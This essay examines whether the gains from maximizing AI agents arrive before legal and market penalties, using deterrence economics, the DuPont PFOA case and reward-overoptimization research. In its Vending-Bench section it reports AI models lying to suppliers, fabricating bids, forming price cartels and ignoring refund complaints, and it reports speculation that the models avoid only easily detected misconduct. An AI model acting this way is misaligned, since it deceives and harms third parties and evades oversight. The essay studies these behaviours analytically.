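# Early gains and late penalties in aggressive AI agent deployment

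## What is claimed about early gains and late penalties?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task on its own over many steps. It can look for suppliers, write to them, negotiate, place an order and pay. The agent's deployer is the company or other body that uses it and profits from it. Every deployer has to decide how aggressively its agent should act.

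A deployer that tells its agent to earn or save as much as possible may see the gains within weeks. If the agent cheats or does damage, a court or legislature may not penalize the deployer until years later, if ever. Some researchers and policy experts worry that this delay rewards recklessness. Others think there is little delay between gains and penalties, because a badly behaved agent drives customers away long before a case reaches court, and because profits are also slow to arrive.

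### Agents that stop and agents that do not

A maximizing agent is an AI agent built or instructed to push a measured target as high as it can. The field has long defined agents in a similar way. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) credits Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, with the view that a rational agent seeks the best expected outcome.

No real program reaches that ideal. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that people and machines have limited information, time and computing power, so they "satisfice", or settle for a good enough solution. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to current AI agents. But Simon's point is about limits on what an agent is able to do. An agent that falls well short of the best plan can still take as much as it is able to, which makes it an imperfect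 maximizing agent. A limited-ambition agent stops at a good enough result, or stays within set bounds, because its designers wanted it to, even where it could get more.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition of this second kind of agent. In its example, an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most ten euros in total. At each step the agent picks a mix of possible actions whose average result stays inside the acceptable range, sees what happens, and adjusts its target for the remaining steps. The procedure doesn't favor spending less than the limit. Since many courses of action usually meet the target, the designers can have the agent choose among them by some other standard, such as caution. The method needs a model of the environment, and it guarantees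 only the average result, so a single errand can still go over budget.

People want such an agent because a measured target never captures everything its owner cares about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the "quantilizer", starts from a range of actions that a human might plausibly take, ranks them by expected payoff, and picks at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent picked at random from the whole human range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, while a hard search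 for the most extreme apple might turn up the rotten one.

People who propose restraint acknowledge that it has drawbacks. MIRI expected it to reduce the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that making an agent optimize less strongly across the board would bring "a significant performance cost", and the company does not expect it to be a cost-effective safety measure. This engineering judgment also implies a commercial temptation to drop the restraint, since whoever does so gets the performance back. However, the loss depends on the kind of limit. In the same document, Google DeepMind is more hopeful about training agents to plan only over short horizons, which need not hurt their performance on short tasks.

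Under a norm of limited ambition, deployers would give their agents targets with a stopping point, rule out certain means of reaching them, and forgo some profit. Parts of such a norm exist. For example, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for how its models should behave, says an agent should fill in missing details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". But that is one company's rule for its own models, and a full norm would have to hold between competitors. A defector is a deployer that uses maximizing agents, or races ahead, while others keep to the norm, and it can do this without breaking any law.

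Defection is self-limiting if its consequences stop it, as when the agent botches orders, clients leave, and fines use up the profit until the defector reforms or fails. It is self-reinforcing if its gains lead to more gains, as when profits fund lower prices, lower prices attract clients, and the clients' data improves the agent. The same company can go through both, and then their order matters a great deal.

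### Harbor and Summit

Suppose two firms, Harbor and Summit, sell a purchasing service to hotels. Both use the same AI agent and keep a fifth of what they save the client. Harbor tells its agent to find an approved supplier for each item at or below an agreed price, place the order, and stop. Summit tells its agent to cut the client's spending as much as possible. All the figures and dates that follow are invented.

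Summit turns its first profit in the second month after launch. A hotel that used to spend $100,000 a month saves $15,000 with Summit or $8,000 with Harbor, so Summit earns $3,000 from it and Harbor $1,600. Hotels notice the difference, and some of Harbor's clients switch to Summit.

In month 3, Summit's agent starts falsely telling suppliers that a rival has quoted a lower price. Suppliers cut their prices, and a small laundry that cannot really afford the cut lays off two people. Nobody complains, because each supplier sees only its own negotiation and takes Summit for a tough customer. In month 15, two suppliers get talking at a trade fair and find that Summit used each one's supposed quote against the other. These twelve months are the detection lag, the time from the start of harmful or norm-breaking conduct until someone able to respond learns of it.

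The suppliers sue in month 18, and a court makes Summit pay in month 45. The remedy lag, the time from detection until a court or regulator makes the deployer pay or stop, is thirty months. Meanwhile, a legislative committee takes up the matter in month 20, and a new rule requiring purchasing agents to keep a record of every quote they cite applies from month 56. The lawmaking lag, the time from the recognition of a problem until a new rule about it applies, is thirty-six months.

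The first two lags run one after the other, since nobody can sue over conduct they have not discovered. The lawmaking lag overlaps with the lawsuit. A new rule usually applies only to future conduct, so it binds Harbor and Summit equally from month 56, and Summit keeps what it earned before then.

By the time Summit pays a penalty, it has collected forty-two months of extra fees, nearly $59,000 from each hotel of that size. The court can take some or all of that money, but it will be harder to take away the hotels that have signed long contracts or the records of thousands of negotiations that Summit has used to improve its agent. A deployer's banked gain is the profit, data, customers or capability it keeps after a penalty.

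A penalty here is any loss a deployer suffers because of aggressive deployment. Courts and regulators impose only some penalties, and the delay before a penalty arrives varies widely by kind.

| Source of the loss | What it could look like for Summit | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own failures | It buys the cheapest towels, which fall apart, and Summit refunds the hotel | Only the failure itself |
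| Customers and suppliers | Hotels cancel; suppliers refuse to quote | They learn of the conduct |
| Insurers | A higher premium, or no cover | A claim or a disclosure, then often the next renewal |
| Courts | Damages or an order to stop | Discovery, proof, and a judgment or settlement |
| Regulators under existing law | A fine or a suspended license | Discovery and an investigation |
| Regulators under a new rule | New duties and fines for breaking them | The whole lawmaking process |

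The towel example is a small case of overoptimization, which means pushing a measured target so hard that the result it was meant to represent gets worse. Such failures may appear immediately or stay hidden for a long time.

The false quotes have a precedent in testing. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, maintains Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year and is told to end up with as much money as possible. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 avoided refunds, coordinated prices and made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, later averaged a record $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI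 Risks*, it made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

These results do not establish that cheating increases earnings. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower competing quote, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. It still finished the head-to-head contest behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to incompetence. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and it often left its machine mostly empty. These comparisons are also between different models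 given the same instruction to maximize. Measuring how much limited ambition reduces earnings would require testing the same model with and without a bound.

In the Fable 5 runs, the model lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs suggests, in what it calls speculation, that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it does. If that held in real deployments, the remaining misconduct would be the kind that takes longest to detect.

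### Why the incentives may be weak

The best-known official statement of the worry is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research summary for governments written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In its passage on market failures, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace" to their source. The harm from Summit's false quotes fits all three descriptions. Each supplier loses a little, the loss comes to light a year later, and from the outside it looks like the result of ordinary bargaining. The suppliers are also third parties, while the hotels, which could punish Summit immediately by leaving, are better off.

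Bengio and colleagues describe other factors that could make matters worse. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. Victims can already sue under contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), but they may struggle to tie the harm to a particular design choice. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the application's builder, the deployer and the user. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened.

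The report supports its sentence on delayed harms with a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-termism in the financial crisis. These are good grounds for a general principle, and tobacco is one of the clearest cases of delayed harm, but none of these sources contains measurements of AI agents. Several of the works behind the claim about competition are mathematical models of idealized races, and the report is suitably cautious, saying that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between what companies want and what is good for society. The report establishes that late penalties would weaken the incentive to be careful, but not that penalties for AI agents are in fact late.

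### The case that penalties come early

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue nearly the reverse in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They say poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. Organizations hand over important decisions in stages, and a system that takes its orders too literally fails in the early stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tries to steal them, its owner switches it off and redesigns it. They expect agents trained to optimize a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

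Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open, led on safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, which is easy to believe for Cruise because its license was revoked. But they draw on only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny with no clear result.

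The argument applies fairly well to Summit. Lying about quotes to get a better price can be fraud under existing law, so the suppliers need not wait for month 56. An insurer that hears about the trade fair may refuse to renew, and hotels may not want their name in the lawsuit. Summit's advantage could also fade without any punishment, because suppliers who learn that its agent always claims a lower quote will raise their opening price, and Harbor can use any honest bargaining trick the agent has found.

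The two sides disagree most about who gets hurt and whether those people can tell. A car crash has a date, a place and a manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as the contrary case. People have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but attributing a particular harm to them is extremely hard, the research remains contested, and neither the market nor regulators reacted quickly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Summit's agent looks more like social media, at least until the trade fair. It serves its paying customers well, so the argument that bad agents are bad for business does not obviously apply to it.

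They also accept that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and that these ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of their own practices. The journalist Derek Thompson, restating their position, lists winner-take-all markets, powerful monopolies and an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up among the normal features of a new technology. If a winner-take-all market forms during that early period, the winner may gain a lead or a size that later penalties can't undo.

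## How large must a late penalty be to cancel an early gain?

Economists usually start with a rule about crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using the same time and money another way. Suppose an offender gains G and has a chance p of paying a penalty F. If the offender cares only about the average result, the offense is worthwhile whenever G is larger than p times F. To cancel the gain, the penalty must be at least G/p. If the chance of paying is one in three, the penalty must be at least three times the gain.

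Becker also accounted for attitudes to risk. Someone who enjoys risk reacts more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and someone who dislikes risk does the opposite. Economists often ignore this for companies, because shareholders who own a little of many companies care mostly about the average outcome.

The rule contains no dates. McCrary (2009), in *Dynamic Perspectives on Crime*, describes crime in Becker's model as "a point-in-time bet". To handle a penalty that arrives years later, the rule needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future cost shrinks in a decision-maker's present reckoning. Listokin (2007), in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, gives the simplest case. If an offender can borrow at 10 percent, a fine of $10 today is as severe as a fine of $11 in a year. When interest compounds continuously at a rate r, a dollar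 grows to e^(rT) dollars over T years, so a penalty that arrives after T years cancels a gain made now only if

F ≥ G·e^(rT)/p

At 10 percent a year, a delay of eleven years roughly triples the penalty needed. So does a fall in p, the chance that the penalty ever arrives, from certainty to one in three. A delay of three or four years adds only a third to a half. At ordinary interest rates, then, a low chance that the penalty ever arrives raises the penalty needed much more than a delay of a few years does.

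### What Summit would have to pay

In the invented story of the two purchasing firms, Summit earns $1,400 a month more than Harbor from each hotel, and a court makes it pay forty-two months after its agent starts lying to suppliers. If the lies account for the whole difference, the gain G is $1,400 a month, not Summit's full $3,000 fee, because Summit could have earned $1,600 by running its agent the way Harbor does.

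Lying earns Summit an extra $1,400 in the first month. At a 10 percent discount rate, a penalty that is certain to arrive forty-two months later must be about $1,990 to cancel that gain. If Summit has only a one-in-three chance of paying, the penalty must be about $5,960. One in three is a guess, but it has some basis. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. The chance of paying must be lower still, since some of those frauds go unpunished.

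Repeating this calculation for every month up to the judgment gives the per-hotel totals below. It assumes that the extra fees end in month 45 whether or not Summit pays.

| Summit's discount rate | Penalty needed if payment is certain | Penalty needed if the chance is one in three |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $58,800 | $176,400 |
| 10 percent a year | $70,400 | $211,200 |
| 20 percent a year | $85,200 | $255,500 |
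| Money doubles every year | $250,000 | $750,000 |

Summit keeps a fifth of what it saves the hotel, so when it gains an extra $1,400 a month, suppliers lose $7,000. Over forty-two months, they lose $294,000 per hotel. If a court made Summit compensate them all in full, lying would be unprofitable in every case in the table except the last, where money doubles every year and the chance of paying is one in three. Full compensation deters lying here because the suppliers' loss is five times Summit's gain, but it requires every supplier to make a claim. If only the two who met at the trade fair recover their losses, the award may be a small fraction of $294,000.

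The required penalty also changes for a hotel that Summit lured away from Harbor. Without the lies, Summit would have earned nothing there, so its gain is the full $3,000 a month, before the cost of serving the client. At 10 percent and one chance in three, the penalty needed is about $453,000, well above what the suppliers lost. A penalty equal to the harm can therefore deter a firm from extracting more from its existing clients without deterring it from taking a rival's clients.

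### Gains that flow until someone notices

Summit does not know in advance when anyone will catch it. Suppose lying earns it an extra g a year until detection, which comes at an average rate of λ times a year. If Summit pays a penalty of F and loses the extra income when it is caught, then until that point it earns g a year against an expected penalty of λF a year. Lying is profitable as long as g is larger than λF. The discount rate does not matter, because each day's income is weighed against the same day's risk. With extra fees of $16,800 a year and an average wait of one year before detection, a penalty of $16,800 would be enough to cancel the gain.

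The discount rate matters again when the penalty comes later than detection. In the story this delay, the remedy lag, is two and a half years. If Summit had to stop lying as soon as the suppliers found out, but paid only after the remedy lag, the penalty needed to cancel its gain would be about $21,600 at a 10 percent discount rate. If it goes on collecting the extra fees until the judgment, the penalty needed is about $69,300. More than two-thirds of that larger penalty is due to the fees Summit collects after the suppliers find out.

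A defector can also choose how often to misbehave. Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, modeled a criminal who is detected sooner if he offends more often. The discount rate on his income from crime, r plus λ in the notation above, therefore depends on how often he offends. Davis concluded that raising the chance of detection is more likely to deter crime than a comparable increase in penalties, regardless of the criminal's attitude to risk. In the formula above, a larger fine only makes detection more expensive, while a higher chance of detection brings the fine sooner and also cuts off the income. A calculating firm in Summit's position would have its agent lie sparingly, so that the suppliers would take longer to compare notes.

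### DuPont's decision of 1984

Companies rarely leave a record of such calculations. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, by Shapira and Zingales, reconstructs DuPont's from thousands of internal documents that lawsuits forced the company to release. DuPont, an American chemical maker, used a substance called PFOA to produce Teflon at a plant in West Virginia.

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two had similar defects. It moved women out of the unit but did not warn the authorities or the neighbors. In 1984 employees found PFOA in tap water they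 had quietly collected nearby.

That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to choose between three options. They could stop using PFOA, which the company estimated would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. They could keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator that would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Or they could continue as before. They chose the third option, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

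The public found out through the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawsuit led to a class action by people who drank the local water, and the settlement funded a large health study. By 2005 DuPont had agreed to pay about $107 million in the class action, about $350 million more for research and medical monitoring, and $16.5 million to settle with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2012 an independent panel linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, thirty-three years after the meeting, DuPont settled about 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670 million.

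Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8 percent, the rate on short-term US government debt in 1984, and got about $100 million in 1984 dollars. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million in the same terms, so it was worth building for shareholders only if DuPont's managers saw at least a 19 percent chance of getting caught and punished. It was well worth building for society, because the damage to health was $369 million by a deliberately low estimate.

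The penalty only had to exceed the cost of an incinerator, not the profits from Teflon, which were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984. In the formula, G is the amount the company saves by skipping the cheapest adequate precaution. For a company deploying an AI agent, that may be far less than the profit from using the agent.

Shapira and Zingales say they cannot know what the executives believed, but they think the perceived chance was below 19 percent. They list four unlikely events behind the large settlement. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the farmers' case. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that such messages could end up in court. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a hazard but were not yet ill claim the cost of medical monitoring. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health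 study instead of mailing out small checks. Even if each event had a one in two chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Almost any outcome seems improbable if you multiply the probabilities of the steps that led to it, and other steps might have led to a similar outcome. For example, other lawyers might have started investigating when 3M announced that it would phase out the chemical. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA let chemical companies report old risks without facing full sanctions. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal and getting away with it.

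The 19 percent figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, and counting it would lower the threshold. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a respected company with a long horizon seemed unlikely to behave this way. That makes the case instructive, but a single case is little evidence of how common such decisions are.

### A tenfold shrinkage in thirty-three years or in three

Shapira and Zingales say that, because of the delay, a $1 billion sanction in 2017 is equivalent to $100 million in 1984. A tenfold reduction over thirty-three years implies a discount rate of about 7 percent a year (the natural logarithm of ten, divided by thirty-three). That is lower than the 9.8 percent they used, because about 40 percent of the money DuPont paid fell due by 2005 rather than in 2017. At 9.8 percent, $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984.

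The timing of the payments greatly affected their 1984 value. The roughly $470 million DuPont had agreed to pay by 2005 accounts for about two-thirds of that value, and the larger 2017 settlement for only about a third. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if the whole process had taken ten years less, the 1984 value would have been $255 million. DuPont's managers would then have had reason to build the incinerator if the chance of punishment was above 7.4 percent.

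If money doubles every year, the same tenfold shrinkage takes about 3.3 years. At that rate, Summit's forty-two-month wait would weaken a penalty slightly more than DuPont's thirty-three-year wait did. People who worry about fast-growing AI companies often have something like this in mind, but the comparison works only if the growth rate can serve as a discount rate, and frequently it can't.

A discount rate measures what a company could earn with the money in the meantime. Summit can use a discount rate of 100% a year if an extra dollar earned by lying, reinvested in the business, becomes two dollars a year later. But a company's revenue can also double for other reasons, such as every hotel starting to try purchasing agents. In that case, Summit's revenue would have doubled without the lies, and each dollar the lies brought in is worth no more than a dollar in the bank.

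Even when an extra dollar does double, the value of an early gain depends on whether the company can borrow cheaply. If lenders offer Summit money at 10 percent, it can fund all its promising projects without lying to anyone, and each dollar it gets by lying saves it only the 10 percent interest. The high rate applies to a company that is short of money, or to gains that no lender can supply, such as clients on long contracts or records of thousands of negotiations.

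Risk also matters. Shapira and Zingales discounted DuPont's profits at 17.1 percent because profits are uncertain, but they used the lower rate for the legal payments, assuming that these do not rise and fall with the economy. A start-up that hopes to double every year may well fail to, so its managers would be wrong to treat that growth as certain when they weigh it against a court-ordered payment.

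Finally, the penalty may grow too. If a regulator fines a company a share of its turnover, or a court awards the losses of every victim, a company that has grown tenfold may owe ten times as much. If the penalty grows as fast as the gain, the delay makes no difference. The doubling rate belongs in the formula only if the penalty stays fixed while the company reinvests a gain it could not have financed any other way, and only while the doubling lasts.

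### Why penalties cannot simply be larger

Under the formula, a legislature could make up for any delay and any low chance of detection by raising F. Becker noted that catching offenders costs money while fines cost almost nothing, so if offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

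A harder limit is that companies cannot pay more than they have. Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If Summit had only $100,000 left per hotel in month 45, a $211,200 penalty would deter it no more than a $100,000 one. Lying would then be profitable, at a discount rate of 10 percent, unless the chance of payment were above 70 percent. Limited liability protects the owners' other property, so they keep whatever they have already taken out. Shapira and Zingales point out that a company can delay a lawsuit while it pays large dividends. Admati and colleagues note that companies already in debt have strong incentives to borrow more, which limits what they can later pay in fines. The limit may loosen over time for a profitable firm, since it will have more to lose by the date of the judgment, but a firm that spends all it earns on growth may have very little cash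 by then.

Statutes also limit fines. A fixed maximum deters a company less as it grows, and setting the maximum as a share of turnover avoids this. Prosecutors may also settle for less than the law allows. According to Admati and colleagues, the head of the US Justice Department's criminal division announced in May 2025 that companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and repair the damage would face no charges. Such offers are meant to raise the chance of detection, but they also lower F. In Admati and colleagues' mathematical model, large reductions in the penalty can lead a company to misbehave more intensely before it reports itself, so that total harm rises even though the misconduct ends sooner.

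A higher penalty also gives a company more reason to hide evidence and prolong lawsuits. DuPont's insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", and the company responded by holding workshops on what employees should not write down. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". If p falls or T lengthens in response to a higher penalty, doubling F will deter less than the formula suggests.

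### The people who decide

The executives who made the choice in 1984 had less to fear than DuPont. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA, nineteen of the twenty-nine members of the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage from 1984 to 2015 for the executives who had sent or received the key documents, and found that only the company's chief medical officer had been named in connection with the scandal. For a manager who will be gone before the penalty comes, p is close to zero no matter how much the company eventually pays.

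Admati and colleagues show how shareholders can undo penalties imposed on managers personally. In their model, a manager divides effort between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it, and the company sets the manager's pay to maximize profit after fines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misconduct would add $20 million to a company's value and that its chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares. The executive would gain $200,000, so an expected personal fine of $300,000 would deter them. If the board raises the stake to 2 percent, the gain becomes $400,000 and the misconduct goes ahead. The company can also insure the executive or promise to cover the fine.

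This result is theoretical and assumes that misconduct is profitable for the company even after fines. If the company would lose money from misconduct, shareholders have no reason to rewrite the pay contract. Pay contracts therefore weaken already weak enforcement but do not undermine a penalty that is large enough to begin with. A deployer of AI agents has an even simpler tool than a pay contract, because it sets the agent's target directly and the agent has no savings or career that a fine could threaten.

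### Does delay weaken deterrence in practice?

So far the arithmetic has assumed that offenders discount future penalties the way a bank discounts future payments. Many experts believe that speed matters for other reasons too. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) reports a survey of crime scholars in which 48 percent thought that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, but 35 percent knew of no evidence on the question.

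Dušek and Traxler studied delays in speeding tickets using speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras first went into service, missing approvals and a large number of cases held up many tickets for up to three months. The researchers used 14,250 tickets from this period, with widely varying delays. Later they arranged for the town's software to process another 11,250 tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Most of the fines were about $40. Because the cameras recorded every passing car, the researchers could see how each driver behaved before and after a ticket.

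Drivers who received a ticket became 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed. The effect lasted, and it was the same whether the ticket came within days or after months. But when a ticket went out four or more weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 percent. Dušek and Traxler argue that this is because drivers learn from any ticket that the cameras work, but also infer from a late one that the office that sent it is slow and may not chase an unpaid fine.

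The speeding result is weaker evidence against the formula than it may seem. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a three-month delay lowers the present value of a $40 fine by about one dollar, too little to expect a driver to notice. The study also measured how people behave after a penalty, whereas the formula concerns whether the prospect of one deters them. Delay still did harm in Říčany, because drivers slowed down only after the ticket arrived. In the meantime they kept speeding, much as Summit keeps collecting fees.

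In a laboratory experiment reported in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), 296 people played a card-guessing game for money. Each player had four chances to cheat by looking at the card, at the expense of a donation to charity. Cheaters had a 25 percent chance of being caught, and those caught were fined and suspended for one round. The researchers varied whether players learned the verdict at once or two rounds later, and whether the punishment then followed immediately or after two more rounds.

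| Timing | Share of opportunities in which players cheated |
|---|---|
| No delay | 38.2 percent |
| Punishment delayed | 53.2 percent |
| Verdict delayed | 50.4 percent |
| Both delayed | 37.5 percent |

Delaying either the verdict or the punishment seemed to encourage cheating, but delaying both returned it to its original level. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a long wait in uncertainty is unpleasant enough to deter people. Neither simple discounting nor the theory that people dread a distant punishment more than a near one can explain the pattern. But each version of the game had only 66 to 85 players, and the evidence for the effect of a delayed verdict was statistically weak. The researchers had also deliberately removed nearly all the ordinary reasons to discount, since the whole session took about 45 minutes and everyone collected their money at the end.

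Research on serious crime covers longer periods. McCrary reports that in Florida, the expected time in detention after an arrest rises by about 230 percent when a young person turns 18 and moves into the adult system, yet the chance of offending falls by only 2 percent. The extra detention lies mostly in the future, and people with short horizons seem to give it little weight. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishment deters strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. These findings are consistent with the importance of p in the formula, but they come from a population that often acts on impulse. In one US program, 65 percent of people tested positive for at least one of five drugs when arrested. A company with lawyers and a finance department should plan ahead better, which could make it easier to deter with a distant penalty or better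 at exploiting one.

A late penalty is dangerous in the case of a growing company because the company can reinvest its early gains. By the time the penalty arrives, the company may find it easier to pay, and more careful competitors may have gone out of business. None of these studies includes this effect. A driver who speeds, for example, gains only a few minutes, which cannot be reinvested and do not put careful drivers out of business. The experiments therefore cannot show that delay is harmless when the offender's gains compound.

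The finding about payments may carry over better. Drivers in Říčany seem to have treated delay as a sign of weak enforcement, and other deployers who watch Summit collect fees for forty-two months may draw the same conclusion. Delay would then reduce deterrence mainly by making companies think punishment is less likely, which could happen even at an ordinary discount rate.

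## How long do the failures of a maximizing agent stay hidden?

In the fictional story of Summit, the detection lag was twelve months. In a real deployment, it may be much longer or much shorter, depending partly on how overoptimization develops. An agent can do damage while its measured results keep improving.

### Why overoptimization can look like success

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a person values several features of the world but can tell an agent about only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually has to improve the features in its instructions at the expense of the rest.

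Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement.

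Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. With these invented values, the system would move through the following stages.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True value rises by a quarter at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. It then falls below its starting level while the measured score keeps rising. The last step is the worst trade, adding 0.14 to the score but lowering true value by 1.86. Designers who watched only the score would see progress throughout, and an early check of true value would also show improvement.

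Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true value must eventually fall, and fall arbitrarily far, under two conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature omitted from the agent's target must be able to get bad enough to matter. The result also assumes that nobody ever changes the target. If the agent could leave the omitted features unchanged, every gain on a suitably chosen target would be a gain in true value.

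The person in this model cares about all four features, but a deployer may not. If Summit's agent buys towels that fall apart, Summit loses money on refunds, so true value falls for Summit too. But if the agent squeezes a laundry until it lays people off, true value falls for the town, while Summit's own results may keep improving until someone finds out. Overoptimization automatically hurts a deployer only if the deployer needs what its agent is using up.

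### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then push a language model toward answers with a high predicted score. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and used the gold model to check the answers' true quality.

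They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The true score R, counted from the starting level, then followed

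R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it shrinks. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, halfway to the point where the gain falls to zero. With reinforcement learning, it peaks about 37 percent of the way to that point. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

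Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the problem remains. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) still warns that this kind of training is prone to over-optimization because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want.

The rise and fall is only one possible pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proved that for a broad family of methods, including best-of-n sampling, the true score changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) found the rise and fall in 19.3 percent of 30,400 results from small simulated decision problems. That share depends heavily on which problems the researchers chose to simulate, so it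 is weak evidence of how often commercial agents follow the pattern.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small example to show why the shape of the true-score curve varies. A system can produce five possible outputs, and a faulty scorer picks the best of a growing number of candidates. When the scorer overrates poor outputs that are rare, the true score rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10, because the rare outputs appear only in large samples. When the scorer overrates a poor output that is already common, the true score falls from the beginning. A scorer that adds the same bonus to every output does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

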